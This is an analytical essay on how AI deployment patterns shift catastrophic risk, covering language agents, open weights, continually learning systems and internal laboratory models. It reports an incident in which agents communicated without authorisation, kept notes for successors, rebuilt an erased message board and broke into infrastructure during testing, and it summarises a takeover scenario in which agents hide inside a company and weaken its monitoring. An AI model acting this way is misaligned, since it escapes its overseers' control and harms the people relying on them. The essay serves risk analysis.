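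Kirk-Giannini replies that Yum should consider only the difference that language agents make. Many of the benefits and harms Yum lists, such as better cancer detection and wider surveillance, would come from general progress in AI whether or not anyone adopted language agents. Yum's list also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, the outcome language agents are meant to prevent. Yum does say that misaligned systems often do little harm, and mentions comical mistranslations, but Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear misalignment are thinking of agents that competently pursue the wrong goal.

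The disagreement depends on how much safer language agents are. Suppose a misalignment catastrophe and a misuse catastrophe would be equally bad. If language agents cut the risk of misalignment from 10% to 1.9%, as in the modest revision of 2023, the risk of catastrophic misuse would have to rise by more than 8.1 percentage points to outweigh the gain. If they cut it only to 9%, a one-point rise in misuse risk would cancel the gain. The evidence since 2023 supports some reduction but not a precise or very large one, so Yum's objection is more serious than it would be if the original figures were right.

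Open-weight agents make it less likely that a few companies or governments will control all of the most capable AI, and they let outside researchers read a model's full reasoning. But once a model's weights are released, nobody can take back its abilities. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the hacking skills of its July agents soon. An early sign of danger would be open models gaining harmful abilities sooner after closed models do. Serious attacks by people with little technical skill would be a later and clearer sign.

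### Systems that keep learning after release

A developer can test a model with fixed weights before release and expect later copies to be the same. If the weights keep changing after release, the tested version is soon no longer the one in use. If each copy had a one in 10,000 chance each week of learning a dangerous habit, a developer with a million copies would have about 100 new cases a week, possibly all different. Copies that learn separately would be less likely to fail together than identical copies, unless the developer combined what they had learned.

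Byrnes describes a more extreme danger in *Foom & Doom* (2025), a pair of essays. He thinks the brain-like AI he expects could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability with little further research, so society would have no period of widespread use in which to notice problems. He also thinks such a system would be harder to align than a language model, which gets much of its behaviour from imitating human writing. A brain-like system would instead act on what it had learned about how to get the outcomes it wanted. Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to design rewards that would make it care about people.

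If Byrnes is right, most lessons from today's language agents won't apply to the kind of system he describes, which no one has built yet. A language agent that updates some of its weights during deployment is more likely in the near term.

The July incident gives a rough idea of how agents can accumulate knowledge after release. Agents left notes for their successors, so projects continued after individual agents had stopped. All of this knowledge was in text, which is much easier to erase than a particular lesson in a network's weights. OpenAI happened to erase an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected system, although the agents created another within days.

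For an agent that learns gradually, an early warning sign would be different results when the developer repeats the same safety tests a month later. For the system Byrnes describes, the only sign might be a small group getting surprising results with very little computing power, and that sign might come too late to help.

The six patterns shift the balance of risks as follows:

| Pattern | More likely | Less likely | Early sign |
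|---|---|---|---|
| A few agents with readable reasoning | Abuse of power by the people who control them | Long, secret schemes by an AI system | Outsiders find incidents before the developer's monitors do |
| A few agents with opaque reasoning | Undetected misalignment, and failures nobody can explain | Rapid copying by rivals | Models do longer tasks without writing anything |
| Many interacting agents | Collusion, conflict and errors that spread | Control by a single system | Groups regularly solve problems that no member can |
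| Narrow services under human direction | Gradual loss of human influence | Schemes by agents with lasting goals | Workers' share of income falls, and reviewers rarely change decisions |
| Cheap open-weight agents | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Control of AI by a few organisations | Open models catch up faster with harmful abilities |
| Systems that keep learning | Dangerous changes after testing, possibly sudden | Identical failures in every copy | Results on the same safety tests change over time |

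### The most common system and the most dangerous one

A design with few users can pose a greater risk of catastrophe than the most widely used one. If each of a million assistants has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, their combined risk is about 0.1%. A single laboratory system with a 1% chance would be ten times as dangerous.

Systems inside laboratories are often newer than those on sale and closer to the code and computers that developers use to build their successors. They may also have fewer safeguards. The July incident involved the last two of these differences, and perhaps the first. OpenAI never meant to release the main model, which was internal, and had reduced its safeguards to find out what it could do. Customers were using much safer systems. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's harness and instructions could make models more than 100 times less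 likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym.

Cotra thinks an AI takeover could begin inside an AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden operation on the company's computers. They would then weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models, and gain more control as the company handed over more of its work. She expects the most capable agents to be able to set up such an operation within about six months. She bases this personal forecast on how much worse the July incident was than earlier cases of cheating. The forecast assumes that agents will keep becoming more capable and more inclined to misbehave, though OpenAI is now trying to reduce that inclination. Cotra acknowledges that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, but worries that later ones could hide easily.

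The systems that companies sell affect the ones they use internally, because sales pay for research and developers train models to do what customers want. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together, which its products also do. Customers with long jobs also value the persistence that kept agents working on impossible exercises. Commercial demand therefore probably helped produce the behaviour that made the internal model dangerous.

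Widespread use also affects which safeguards developers have ready. OpenAI already monitored written reasoning in most internal use of its coding agents, and after July it extended this monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It could do so quickly because its models still wrote down much of their reasoning. If the market had favoured a fully opaque design, OpenAI could not have used this safeguard on internal systems with that design.

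Finally, deployment determines what a rogue system could reach. In Cotra's scenario, control of an AI company leads to control of much else only because governments and armies depend on its systems. The same failure at the company would do less damage if most organisations used AI for advice and could manage without it.

Deployment patterns are only loosely linked to these risks, because a company can build an internal system unlike anything it sells. In July, OpenAI had good safeguards for its products that it did not apply to its evaluations. Estimating the risk of a misalignment catastrophe therefore requires knowing what laboratories run internally, which sales figures don't show. Market share is more useful for estimating the risk of gradual disempowerment, which comes from widespread use itself.
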